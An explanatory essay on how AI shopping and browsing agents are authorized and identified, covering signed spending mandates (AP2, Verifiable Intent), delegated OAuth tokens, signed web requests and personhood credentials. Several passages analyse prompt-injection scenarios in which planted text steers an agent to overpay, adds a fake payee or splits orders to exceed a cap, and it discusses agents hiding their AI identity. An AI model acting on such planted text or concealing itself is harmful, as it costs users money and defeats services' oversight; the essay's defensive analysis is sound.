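Services should be able to require agents to identify themselves. This adds almost no work for the customer and lets the service limit an agent that misbehaves. But identification also makes agents easier to block, and some websites already turn away agents that disclose that they are AI. The requirement is therefore fair only if the service also publishes its security conditions and admits any agent that meets them, including its competitors' agents. Its own agent should have to meet the same conditions.

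By this standard, the banks' restrictions are easier to defend than Amazon's. A mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse, and a bank that offers read-only access to every vetted agent still lets customers choose which one to use. A shop that admits only its own agent should have to show that other agents pose a danger that disclosure and spending limits wouldn't address. US law doesn't generally impose that duty, because businesses can usually choose whom they deal with. The duty would probably have to come from competition authorities or new legislation.

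Until that changes, an agent should stop when it meets a clear refusal, as it should at a CAPTCHA on a site that bans agents. Otherwise, its user could lose the account.

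## Signed spending mandates for agents that pay

When an agent logs in to a bank with its user's password, the bank gets no record of what the user asked for. A mandate is a signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy or pay for, and on what conditions. The shop and the bank can check it before any money moves.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a compatible design it developed with Google. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that both companies had contributed their work to its Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. Google released version 0.2 of AP2 the same day. According to PPC Land, this version added "Human Not Present" payments, which an agent makes while its user is away.

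### Who signs what

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and the companies that handle the money check it. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not chosen yet. A closed mandate approves a particular order at a particular price.

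A user who is present at checkout sees the final order and signs the closed mandates directly. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose. The mandates matter more when the user is away. In that case, the user signs open mandates in advance, the agent later signs the closed ones, and the companies that check them receive both.

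| Signed object | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The merchant | Items, prices and terms | The merchant, when the agent returns it with a mandate |
| Open checkout mandate | The user, in advance | Allowed merchants and items, the agent's public key, an expiry time | The merchant |
| Open payment mandate | The user, in advance | Spending cap, allowed payees and cards, the agent's public key, an expiry time | The wallet or bank that supplies the card, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |
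| Closed checkout mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant's signed order and a hash of it | The merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Exact amount, payee, card and the same hash | The wallet or bank, the card network and the payment processor |
| Receipts | The merchant for the order, the payment processor for the payment | Success or an error, and a hash of the closed mandate | Whoever examines a later dispute |

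Both closed mandates contain a hash of the same order, so someone who steals an approved payment mandate can't use it to pay for something else.

The user approves mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a wallet or banking app. This surface has to run ordinary code without an AI model, so planted text can't make it skip the fingerprint check.

### The €180 flight, step by step

The traveller who went to bed wanted any flight to Lisbon for up to €200. AP2 can't express that directly. Its payment mandate has a field for named payees but none for a category such as airlines. Its checkout mandate limits items by their ID numbers and has no field for a destination or travel date.

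Suppose, then, that three airlines offer five suitable flights on 14 January, and that each flight has a fixed ID. The traveller's bank supplies the card and also provides the trusted surface, which AP2 permits. The open payment mandate would look like this:

| Field | The traveller's limit |
|---|---|
| Amount range | At most 20,000 cents, in euros |
| Allowed payees | Three named airlines |
| Allowed payment instruments | One card |
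| Reference | A hash of the open checkout mandate, which allows one of the five flights |
| Agent's key | The public key of the traveller's agent |
| Expiry | 7 a.m. |

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. The mandates in its own examples last an hour.

The purchase then goes as follows:

1. At 11 p.m., the agent drafts both open mandates and sends them to the bank's app.
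2. The app shows the limits and asks for a fingerprint. When the traveller approves, the app signs both mandates with the traveller's key.
3. At 3 a.m., one of the five flights drops to €180. The agent selects it, and the airline signs the order.
4. The agent's software prepares the closed mandates for that order and signs them with the agent's key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the bank. The bank checks them and returns a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this order.
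6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the airline, which checks that the order is its latest version and that the mandate allows the flight.
7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and charges €180. The processor and the airline then issue signed receipts.

In simplified form, the two signatures on the payment are:

open = Sign(traveller's key, limits ‖ agent's public key)

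closed = Sign(agent's key, amount ‖ payee ‖ hash of order ‖ hash of open mandate)

The first shows that the traveller's key approved these limits for this agent, and the second shows that the agent applied them to this order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests that ordinary code should check each closed mandate before signing it. The AI model could then request a signature but couldn't produce one itself.

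The checkout mandate doesn't show the airline the €200 cap. This helps the traveller, because an airline that knew the cap could charge €199. However, the payment processor sees the payment mandate, and AP2 allows an airline to be its own processor, so the airline could still learn the cap.

A valid mandate doesn't guarantee that the payment goes through. Any party can still ask the sleeping traveller to approve the payment. A European bank may have to ask, because dynamic linking requires approval of a specific amount and payee, and a cap shared by three airlines specifies neither.

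### A fare of €230

If the fare has risen to €230 by checkout, the airline signs an order for 23,000 cents, and the agent's software should refuse to sign a payment mandate for it. If the software signs anyway, the bank compares 23,000 with the cap of 20,000, refuses to issue a token and returns a signed receipt with an error. Some AP2 errors end the attempt, and another lets the user return and approve the order in person. A price above the cap could fit either type, so banks might handle it differently.

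A manipulated agent could try to exceed the cap. If it changes 20,000 to 25,000 in the open mandate, the traveller's signature no longer matches. If it writes €200 in the payment mandate and attaches that to the €230 order, the bank may issue a token, because it sees only a hash of the order. But the token covers only €200, so the payment processor should reject a €230 charge.

The checkout mandate also rules out some extras that stay under the cap. Suppose the airline adds a €15 bag to the €180 fare as a separate item. The €195 total is under the cap, but the airline still has to refuse the order because the traveller allowed one flight and nothing else. An order for two of the five permitted flights would fail for the same reason.

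This works only if every party reads the cap in the same unit. AP2 defines the cap in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that read the traveller's cap of 20,000 cents as 20,000 euros would allow the €230 fare.

### Mastercard's layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of up to three signed layers. The company that supplies the card signs the first layer, which lasts about a year and links the user's email address and the card's last four digits to a key on the user's device.

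The user's device signs the second layer. If the user is present, this layer contains the final order and lasts about 15 minutes. If the user will be away, it contains the spending limits and the agent's public key, and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days.

The agent signs the third layer, which exists only when the user is away and expires after about five minutes. One part gives the card network the payment details, and the other gives the merchant the order. A shared hash links the two parts, as in AP2.

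Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their permission, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it. But the two overlap a good deal, since both contain spending limits, an agent's key and a hash of the order.

For the Lisbon flight, AP2's short expiry times are safer. With a 24-hour lifetime, limits the traveller signed at 11 p.m. would still be valid the following evening, when the traveller might already have booked another way. Verifiable Intent also lets software enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as a product's colour or size are only informational. If the traveller had asked for a window seat in the description, the airline would not have to check for one.

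### Whose key signs for the user

In AP2, a signature made with someone else's key can count as the user's. Under one arrangement, a company such as a bank issues the user a credential, and the user's wallet or banking app signs mandates with it. Under the other, the agent's provider gets the user's approval through its app and then signs with its own key. AP2's sample open mandates use a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

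The difference matters if the traveller denies having approved one of the airlines. In the first arrangement, the bank can point to a signature from the traveller's own credential. Verifiable Intent requires a biometric step before an agent can complete a purchase, according to an article on the FIDO Alliance's site, so a thief would need to get past the phone's biometric check as well as the agent.

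In the second arrangement, the evidence that the traveller approved the purchase is a statement from the AI company, which may be partly to blame for it. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key where the agent can't access it, but an airline can't easily confirm that it does. This arrangement is simpler because users need no credential in advance. Even so, banks should insist on the first arrangement for purchases made while the user is away, since those are the most likely to be disputed.

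### What the record proves in a dispute

If the traveller wakes up and complains about the booking, the card network can recompute the hashes, verify the signatures and compare the limits with the order. If every check succeeds, the network knows which limits the traveller's key signed, which order the agent's key signed, and which flight and price the airline offered.

Signed mandates would settle several disputes that are hard to settle now. If the agent paid €260 despite a €200 limit, the bank could no longer say it never saw the limit, which AP2 would have required it to enforce. If an airline issued a ticket for the wrong date, it would also have signed an order showing the right one.

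Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard's record will let everyone resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". The record should make the facts clearer, but it doesn't determine who pays. Both specifications leave dispute handling to others.

The evidence may also be hard to get. The bank keeps the payment mandate, which contains only a hash of the order. The airline and the agent's provider hold the order itself, and AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request it. The traveller's bank might therefore have to ask the airline for evidence that would help the traveller's case. Card networks could fix this by requiring merchants to hand over the order or lose the dispute.

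The record can't prove the traveller understood the limits. AP2's specification treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but that claim is too strong. The agent drafts the mandates, so planted text could lead it to add a fake airline before the traveller signs, and the traveller would notice only by reading carefully.

The confirmation screen might not match the mandate. In one of AP2's examples, where a customer buys a rabbit for $150, the agent's request contains the screen's text separately from the mandate data. As with other approval prompts, the wallet should fill in the details itself, here from the mandate.

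The record also does not show that the agent chose well. If the agent booked a €180 flight with a long stopover when a direct one cost €140, all the signatures would still be valid. The mandate does not list the flights the agent considered. The agent's provider could keep such a list, but the traveller would have to trust the provider's copy.

### Losses under the cap

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to limit the damage. Mastercard is more confident about such threats, writing that "we also know how to stop them", and suggests filtering what an agent reads and restricting what it can access. Those measures are worth taking, but AP2's assumption is a safer basis for a payment system, because a system designed around it still limits the loss if the filters fail.

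Suppose a fare-comparison page contains hidden text that causes the agent to choose a €195 flight over an equally good one at €150. Both airlines are on the traveller's list, so every check succeeds and the traveller loses €45. The signed record looks the same as if the agent had made a mistake.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes prompt-injection tests on a working AP2 prototype. It lists both fraudulent purchases and leaks of payment data as dangers, and a spending cap doesn't prevent leaks. The tests date from January, so they don't cover AP2 version 0.2.

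The cap may also fail to limit the total. AP2 tells an agent not to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a manipulated agent could ignore that. It could send each of the three airlines a separate €190 order, each under the €200 cap, and the traveller would owe €570. AP2 says that banks, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but doesn't require them to. The FIDO group should make that check compulsory, because the bank can count the payments even if the agent misbehaves.

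An agent could also avoid mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a standard for orders between agents and shops, a shop that uses the AP2 extension must refuse to complete an order without a checkout mandate. But the extension is active only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. Where it isn't active, an agent with the user's card number can try to pay as anyone else would. A user who relies on mandates should therefore not give the agent card details.

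### The card networks' own tokens

Mastercard and Visa also have tokens for agents that stand in for the card number, so the agent never holds the number. The Legal Context Protocol, which is third-party documentation, explains that Mastercard registers agents and issues tokens with a changing security code. The code fits the card fields on an ordinary checkout page, so shops don't need to install new software.

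ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's blog post about Mastercard's system, describes credentials restricted by merchant category, amount and time. If that is right, a limit such as "any airline, up to €200, before 7 a.m." is easier to set up in Mastercard's system than with AP2's list of payees.

A token alone shows that a registered agent is paying within the limits on the card. It doesn't show which flight the traveller allowed, so it would be little help if the agent booked the wrong date. AP2 uses both a signed mandate and a token, so the wallet or bank can check the mandate before it obtains the token from the network. For small routine purchases, a token with a low limit may be enough. The mandate is more useful for a flight, where a wrong date or name can cost as much as the ticket.

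### What is in use in late 2026

The tokens reached the market first. According to PPC Land, Mastercard launched its Agent Pay system in January 2026, and Visa announced its own token infrastructure the same day. In March, Fourez wrote that Mastercard would add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay "in the coming months". A blog post by ATXP, a vendor, mentions a live pilot with the bank Santander that month, but that alone is weak evidence of regular use.

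AP2 is at an earlier stage. Developers can download its code and run sample shopping agents, but the samples use simulated payment providers. In August, AP2's documentation still described delegating whole purchases as something users would do "in the near future". It separately described a Google feature that buys items on a shop's website at the user's direction, so an agent can pay without using mandates.

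The payment processor Worldline explains AP2 to its customers with the example of an agent that buys a one-way flight when the price drops below €300. Its guide uses the terms "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate", which version 0.2 of AP2 replaced. The guide shows that processors are interested, but not that anyone has bought a flight this way.

The FIDO Alliance has published its April announcement and Kaushik's explanation of how the two designs fit together. Neither document is a technical standard, and PPC Land noted in April that the alliance had given no timeline for drafts. A bank that wants to accept mandates now has to work from AP2 version 0.2 or Mastercard's draft version 0.1, and may have to change its software when FIDO publishes its own specification.

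## Agent credentials for signing in and browsing

A spending mandate such as AP2's covers payment, but an agent planning a trip must first search for fares and may need to check the points balance in the traveller's frequent-flyer account. Most agents do this by posing as the traveller, using an ordinary-looking browser and the traveller's own password or code. An agent with its own credential could identify itself to the airline as an agent and still get access.

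The main designs give the airline different information:

| Credential | What the airline learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access token | Whose account it is, which agent is acting and what the user allowed | Whether the agent is following the user's instructions |
| Signed web request | Which web address vouches for the agent | Which user sent the agent and what that user wants |
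| Personhood credential | A distinct person stands behind the agent | Who the person is and what they allowed |

### Access tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to a user's account on another, much as banks give budgeting apps read-only tokens. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. Access can continue while the user is offline, which would suit an agent that works overnight.

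An ordinary OAuth token may name only the user. If an agent presents one, the airline's records show the traveller doing everything the agent did. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this impersonation and says that it destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable. An extension called token exchange, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a token name both. For the frequent-flyer account, it might work like this:

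1. The traveller signs in on the airline's page with a passkey and agrees that the agent may read bookings and hold seats. The agent's software receives a token that records this permission.
2. The software sends that token to the airline's token server, together with another token that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks both and returns a new token, which names the traveller and the agent and expires after 15 minutes.
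4. The agent attaches the new token to each request. The booking system checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted actions before it responds.

The new token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "airline-token-server",
  "aud": "airline-booking-system",
  "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "ai-agent-77" },
  "scope": "bookings:read seats:hold",
  "iat": 1796893200,
  "exp": 1796894100
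}
```

In this token, "sub" is the account holder, "act" is the agent acting for them, "iss" is the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the system that should accept it. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970, so the token is valid from 9:00 to 9:15 UTC on 10 December 2026. The server signs the contents, so the agent can't add a permission to spend points, and the booking system refuses if the agent tries to spend 80,000 of them.

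Planted text could still make the agent misuse the access the token does allow. The agent can also keep exchanging the original permission for new 15-minute tokens until that permission expires or someone cancels it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, adds that anyone who gets hold of an ordinary token can use it. The post points to DPoP, a method in which the agent proves with each request that it holds a private key linked to the token.

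Token exchange for agents is ready to use. FusionAuth, which sells sign-in software, has added it to its product, but one vendor's release doesn't show how many services have switched it on.

South and colleagues go further and have the user sign the permission. The user signs in with an identity provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with" button, and registers the agent there. The agent then carries one token that identifies the user and one that describes the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets any limits and an expiry time. An airline that trusts the provider can check all three, even if it has never dealt with this agent. In a dispute, the airline would have the traveller's own signature, whereas in token exchange it has only its server's record that the traveller agreed.

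The token that describes the agent can also show a service what the agent can't do. In one of the paper's examples, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal as a doctor and opens a patient's records, which include a video assessment it can't process. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat that it didn't use everything in the records. If the token had stated that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have asked for a human to review the assessment.

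However, a central identity provider may be able to log which services a user's agents visit. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that an agent can present without always going through one provider, and they can be limited to the facts a service needs. Less software supports them, particularly for cancelling a credential after it has been issued.

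South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the agent's limits in plain language, an AI model turn the description into formal rules, and the user check those rules before ordinary software enforces them. They prefer rules about data and tools to rules about tasks. Software can easily enforce "may not read passport details", but not "may only do things that help plan my holiday". The model can mistranslate an instruction, and a user who sees too many rules will approve them without reading them. An airline would therefore do better to offer a few fixed choices, such as "view only" or "view and hold seats".

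Permissions are harder to check when agents pass work to one another. The traveller's agent might pass the hotel search to a specialist agent, which passes part of it to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, would bar agents from passing on more permission than they have and require services to check the whole chain. The token exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents but requires services to base access decisions only on the current one. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the permission back to the person who gave it.

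The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the standard that OIDC-A would extend, published a whitepaper on agents in October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues). According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the whitepaper argues that agents need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails, partly because the same agent may switch between working independently and working for a user. The foundation's members advised the US government in March 2026, according to the foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*. Because a whitepaper can't set exactly which fields an airline should accept, different services may still build incompatible versions.

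### Signed web requests

A fare search needs no account, so the airline has no user to look up. It may only want to know whose software is visiting. Web Bot Auth lets the company that runs an agent, its operator, sign the agent's requests. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google and works as follows:

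1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent asks the airline for a page of fares. It adds a signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the key.
3. The airline fetches the key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. The airline decides whether to serve the page, slow the agent down or refuse.

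In simplified form, the signature is:

signature = Sign(operator's key, airline's domain ‖ key address ‖ creation time ‖ expiry time)

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. If the address is on OpenAI's website, the airline has good reason to think that OpenAI vouches for the agent. If the address is on a website registered yesterday, the signature only lets the airline recognise the same visitor next time. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

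The signature is also a poor substitute for a login. A minimal signature covers the airline's domain but not the page or the contents of a form, so anyone who copies it can reuse it across the airline's site until it expires, which the draft recommends should take no more than 24 hours. An agent can sign more of the request, and should for anything beyond reading public pages. If someone steals the operator's key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but airlines will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies.

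The signature doesn't identify the user, so rate limits can be unfair. An airline might allow 20,000 searches a day from one operator, whose 10,000 ordinary users each want to make one. If a ticket reseller's agent at the same operator makes 15,000 searches, only 5,000 remain, and half of the ordinary users can't search. The airline can't single out the reseller. The draft advises against giving each person a separate key, since websites could use those keys to track people, so the operator should set its own limits for each user.

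Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose another method that would let a website admit wanted bots and limit how many requests they make without linking a request to a particular sender. Their July document is also a draft, and the IETF working group itself has so far worked on ordinary signatures.

Large companies began using Web Bot Auth before it was a standard. In late August, OpenAI signed its agents' requests and Amazon's agent browser for developers signed its requests by default, according to the *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a website-analysis company. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver or protect other companies' websites, could check the signatures. In May, Google was testing the method with some of its agents, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026).

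Even so, Lumar called the method "still niche on the open web", and according to its updated page, the IETF group adopted its first draft only in September. Lumar names adopters but doesn't give the number of websites that admit signed agents. Cloudflare's support means that many websites could check signatures, but it doesn't show that they do or that they then let the agent in.

### Proof that a person stands behind the agent

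Neither a signature nor an account token stops one person from sending a hundred agents under a hundred accounts. To address this, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Personhood credentials* that a trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder could prove to a website that they are a person without giving a name, and websites couldn't link the holder's visits to different sites, even with the issuer's help.

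One common design works like this. The issuer checks the person once and approves a secret number that stays on the person's phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone calculates a pseudonym:

pseudonym = Hash(secret ‖ website's name)

The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from an approved secret without revealing which one. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, but their pseudonyms on different websites are unrelated. If the person uses an agent, the phone can include the agent's public key in the proof, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. An airline could then limit each person to 20 searches a day, however many agents they use.

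South and colleagues suggest combining such credentials with delegation, so that websites meant for people could admit agents sent by verified people. This would help a forum keep out bot networks while still admitting members' assistants. But it wouldn't show that a member was present or had read what their agent posted.

People could also sell their credentials. If each sold for $5, 1,000 fake poll votes would cost $5,000, while CAPTCHA-solving services charge at most $5 for 1,000 challenges. Credentials would therefore make cheating much more expensive, but wouldn't end it. If a website accepted credentials from three issuers that didn't compare records, one person could vote three times and still look honest.

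The best-known working system is World ID, which began in 2023, before the proposal. Its makers, who include OpenAI's Sam Altman, use a metal orb to scan people's irises and check that nobody enrols twice. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. The underlying cryptography is now also used for less contentious purposes. In July 2025, for example, Google released code that lets someone prove they are over 18 without showing the rest of their identity document.

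The iris scans illustrate the privacy objection. People can't replace an iris as easily as a stolen password, and an issuer that holds a record of everyone's body could attract hackers. Defenders can reply that the proposal doesn't require biometrics, since a government could issue credentials from records it already has. World's makers also say the orb deletes its images by default. But unlinkable pseudonyms protect only people who reveal nothing else, and an airline still learns a passenger's name when it sells a ticket. Websites might also get used to asking for proof and then ask for more, such as age or nationality.

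Using official records excludes more people. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity in 2021. Others have documents but no suitable phone, or have good reason to avoid the authority that issues the credential. Supporters answer that several kinds of issuer could serve different people, but that brings back the problem of one person holding several credentials. They also say the credential would be voluntary, but people couldn't manage without it if most large websites required it.

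Websites should therefore ask for personhood credentials only where they need to count people, such as in a poll or for a free trial limited to one per person, and they should offer an alternative. For a fare search, a modest limit on requests is enough, and the website doesn't need to ask anything about the visitor.

### FIDO, NIST and the EU wallet proposal

Airlines are unlikely to support a different credential for every agent, so several bodies are trying to agree on common ones. The FIDO Alliance, which developed passkeys with W3C, launched its Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group in April 2026. The group wants to let agents sign in without the user's password, and to let users see what the agents did and withdraw permission. The alliance says the group also plans to define which actions count as the user's and which as the agent's.

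The group's membership is promising because it includes both companies that run agents and a retailer that blocks them. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*. OpenAI has also joined FIDO's board, saying it wants to take part in "emerging work to evolve authentication for agentic intelligence" (Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Joins FIDO Alliance to Shape How Phones Authenticate AI Agents*).

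The group has produced little so far. FIDO's account of it lists no published specification, and in August NIST described FIDO's work on credentials for agents as "still in early phases". In September, FIDO's chief executive was still making the general case for open standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

NIST is working mainly on agents inside organisations. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), opens with questions about how enterprises use agents. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the planned project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. An airline would put most travellers' agents in that category. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

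NIST has since published a summary of the comments but is still deciding on the project's scope, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page by NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge. On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued related final guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which apply whether or not an agent holds the token. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agents.

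NIST's August post explains why consumers' agents are more difficult to handle than workplace agents. An employer can register every agent that works on its systems, but an airline has little control over what its customers use. The post concludes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing passwords. I think this is the best test for any of these designs. Letting an agent read emailed codes takes one tap, so people will choose that over a delegated token that takes five screens to set up.

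Europe may have an easier route because EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials. WE BUILD, a consortium that tests uses for these wallets, has proposed making them part of a trusted identity system for agents, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*. A traveller's wallet might sign a statement that a particular agent may view the frequent-flyer account until Friday. The airline could check the statement against a credential from the traveller's government, and the traveller wouldn't need to create a new key for every agent provider.

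The proposal is a "non-paper", an informal document meant to start a policy discussion, so no airline can implement it yet. Revealing the traveller's identity through the wallet would also be excessive for a fare search. From late 2027, banks and some other companies will have to accept the wallets when they identify customers, but that duty doesn't extend to accepting the customer's agent.

### Why an agent may still do better by hiding

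All these credentials help a service decide whether to admit an agent, but the service can still refuse. Akamai, for example, lets websites allow, challenge, delay or block a bot that has a valid signature. An agent that identifies itself could therefore face a CAPTCHA that an unsigned agent in an ordinary browser would not.

In the study of agent blocking described earlier, websites turned away declared agents about one time in five. At that rate, a declared agent comparing fares at ten airlines would lose access to two on average and, if refusals are independent, would have only an 11% chance of seeing all ten. Its user might miss the cheapest flight and switch to an agent that does not declare itself. Agents should be honest about what they are, but users and operators will find that principle hard to follow if websites turn honest agents away this often.

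Websites can change this by rewarding agents that declare themselves. An airline could let signed agents skip the CAPTCHA, within a published limit, and send them fares in a format that software can read easily. This would also save the airline money, since an agent reading a short list of fares wouldn't need to load 20 pages of photographs. Unsigned visitors would still get the ordinary site. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a bot or is evading anything, and most people's browsers will never send one.

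Services will probably take years to accept agent credentials, even if the incentives improve. Passkeys have had the support of Apple, Google and Microsoft since 2022 and solve a problem that every service has. Biometric Update cites data in which 93% of organisations had started adopting them but only 13% had deployed them at scale. There is less agreement on agent credentials, and some services would prefer that agents didn't visit.

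In Amazon's dispute with Meta, signed requests would let Muse identify itself, and a delegated token would mean it didn't have to store customers' credentials. But no credential would resolve the objection that Muse bypasses Amazon's personalised recommendations.
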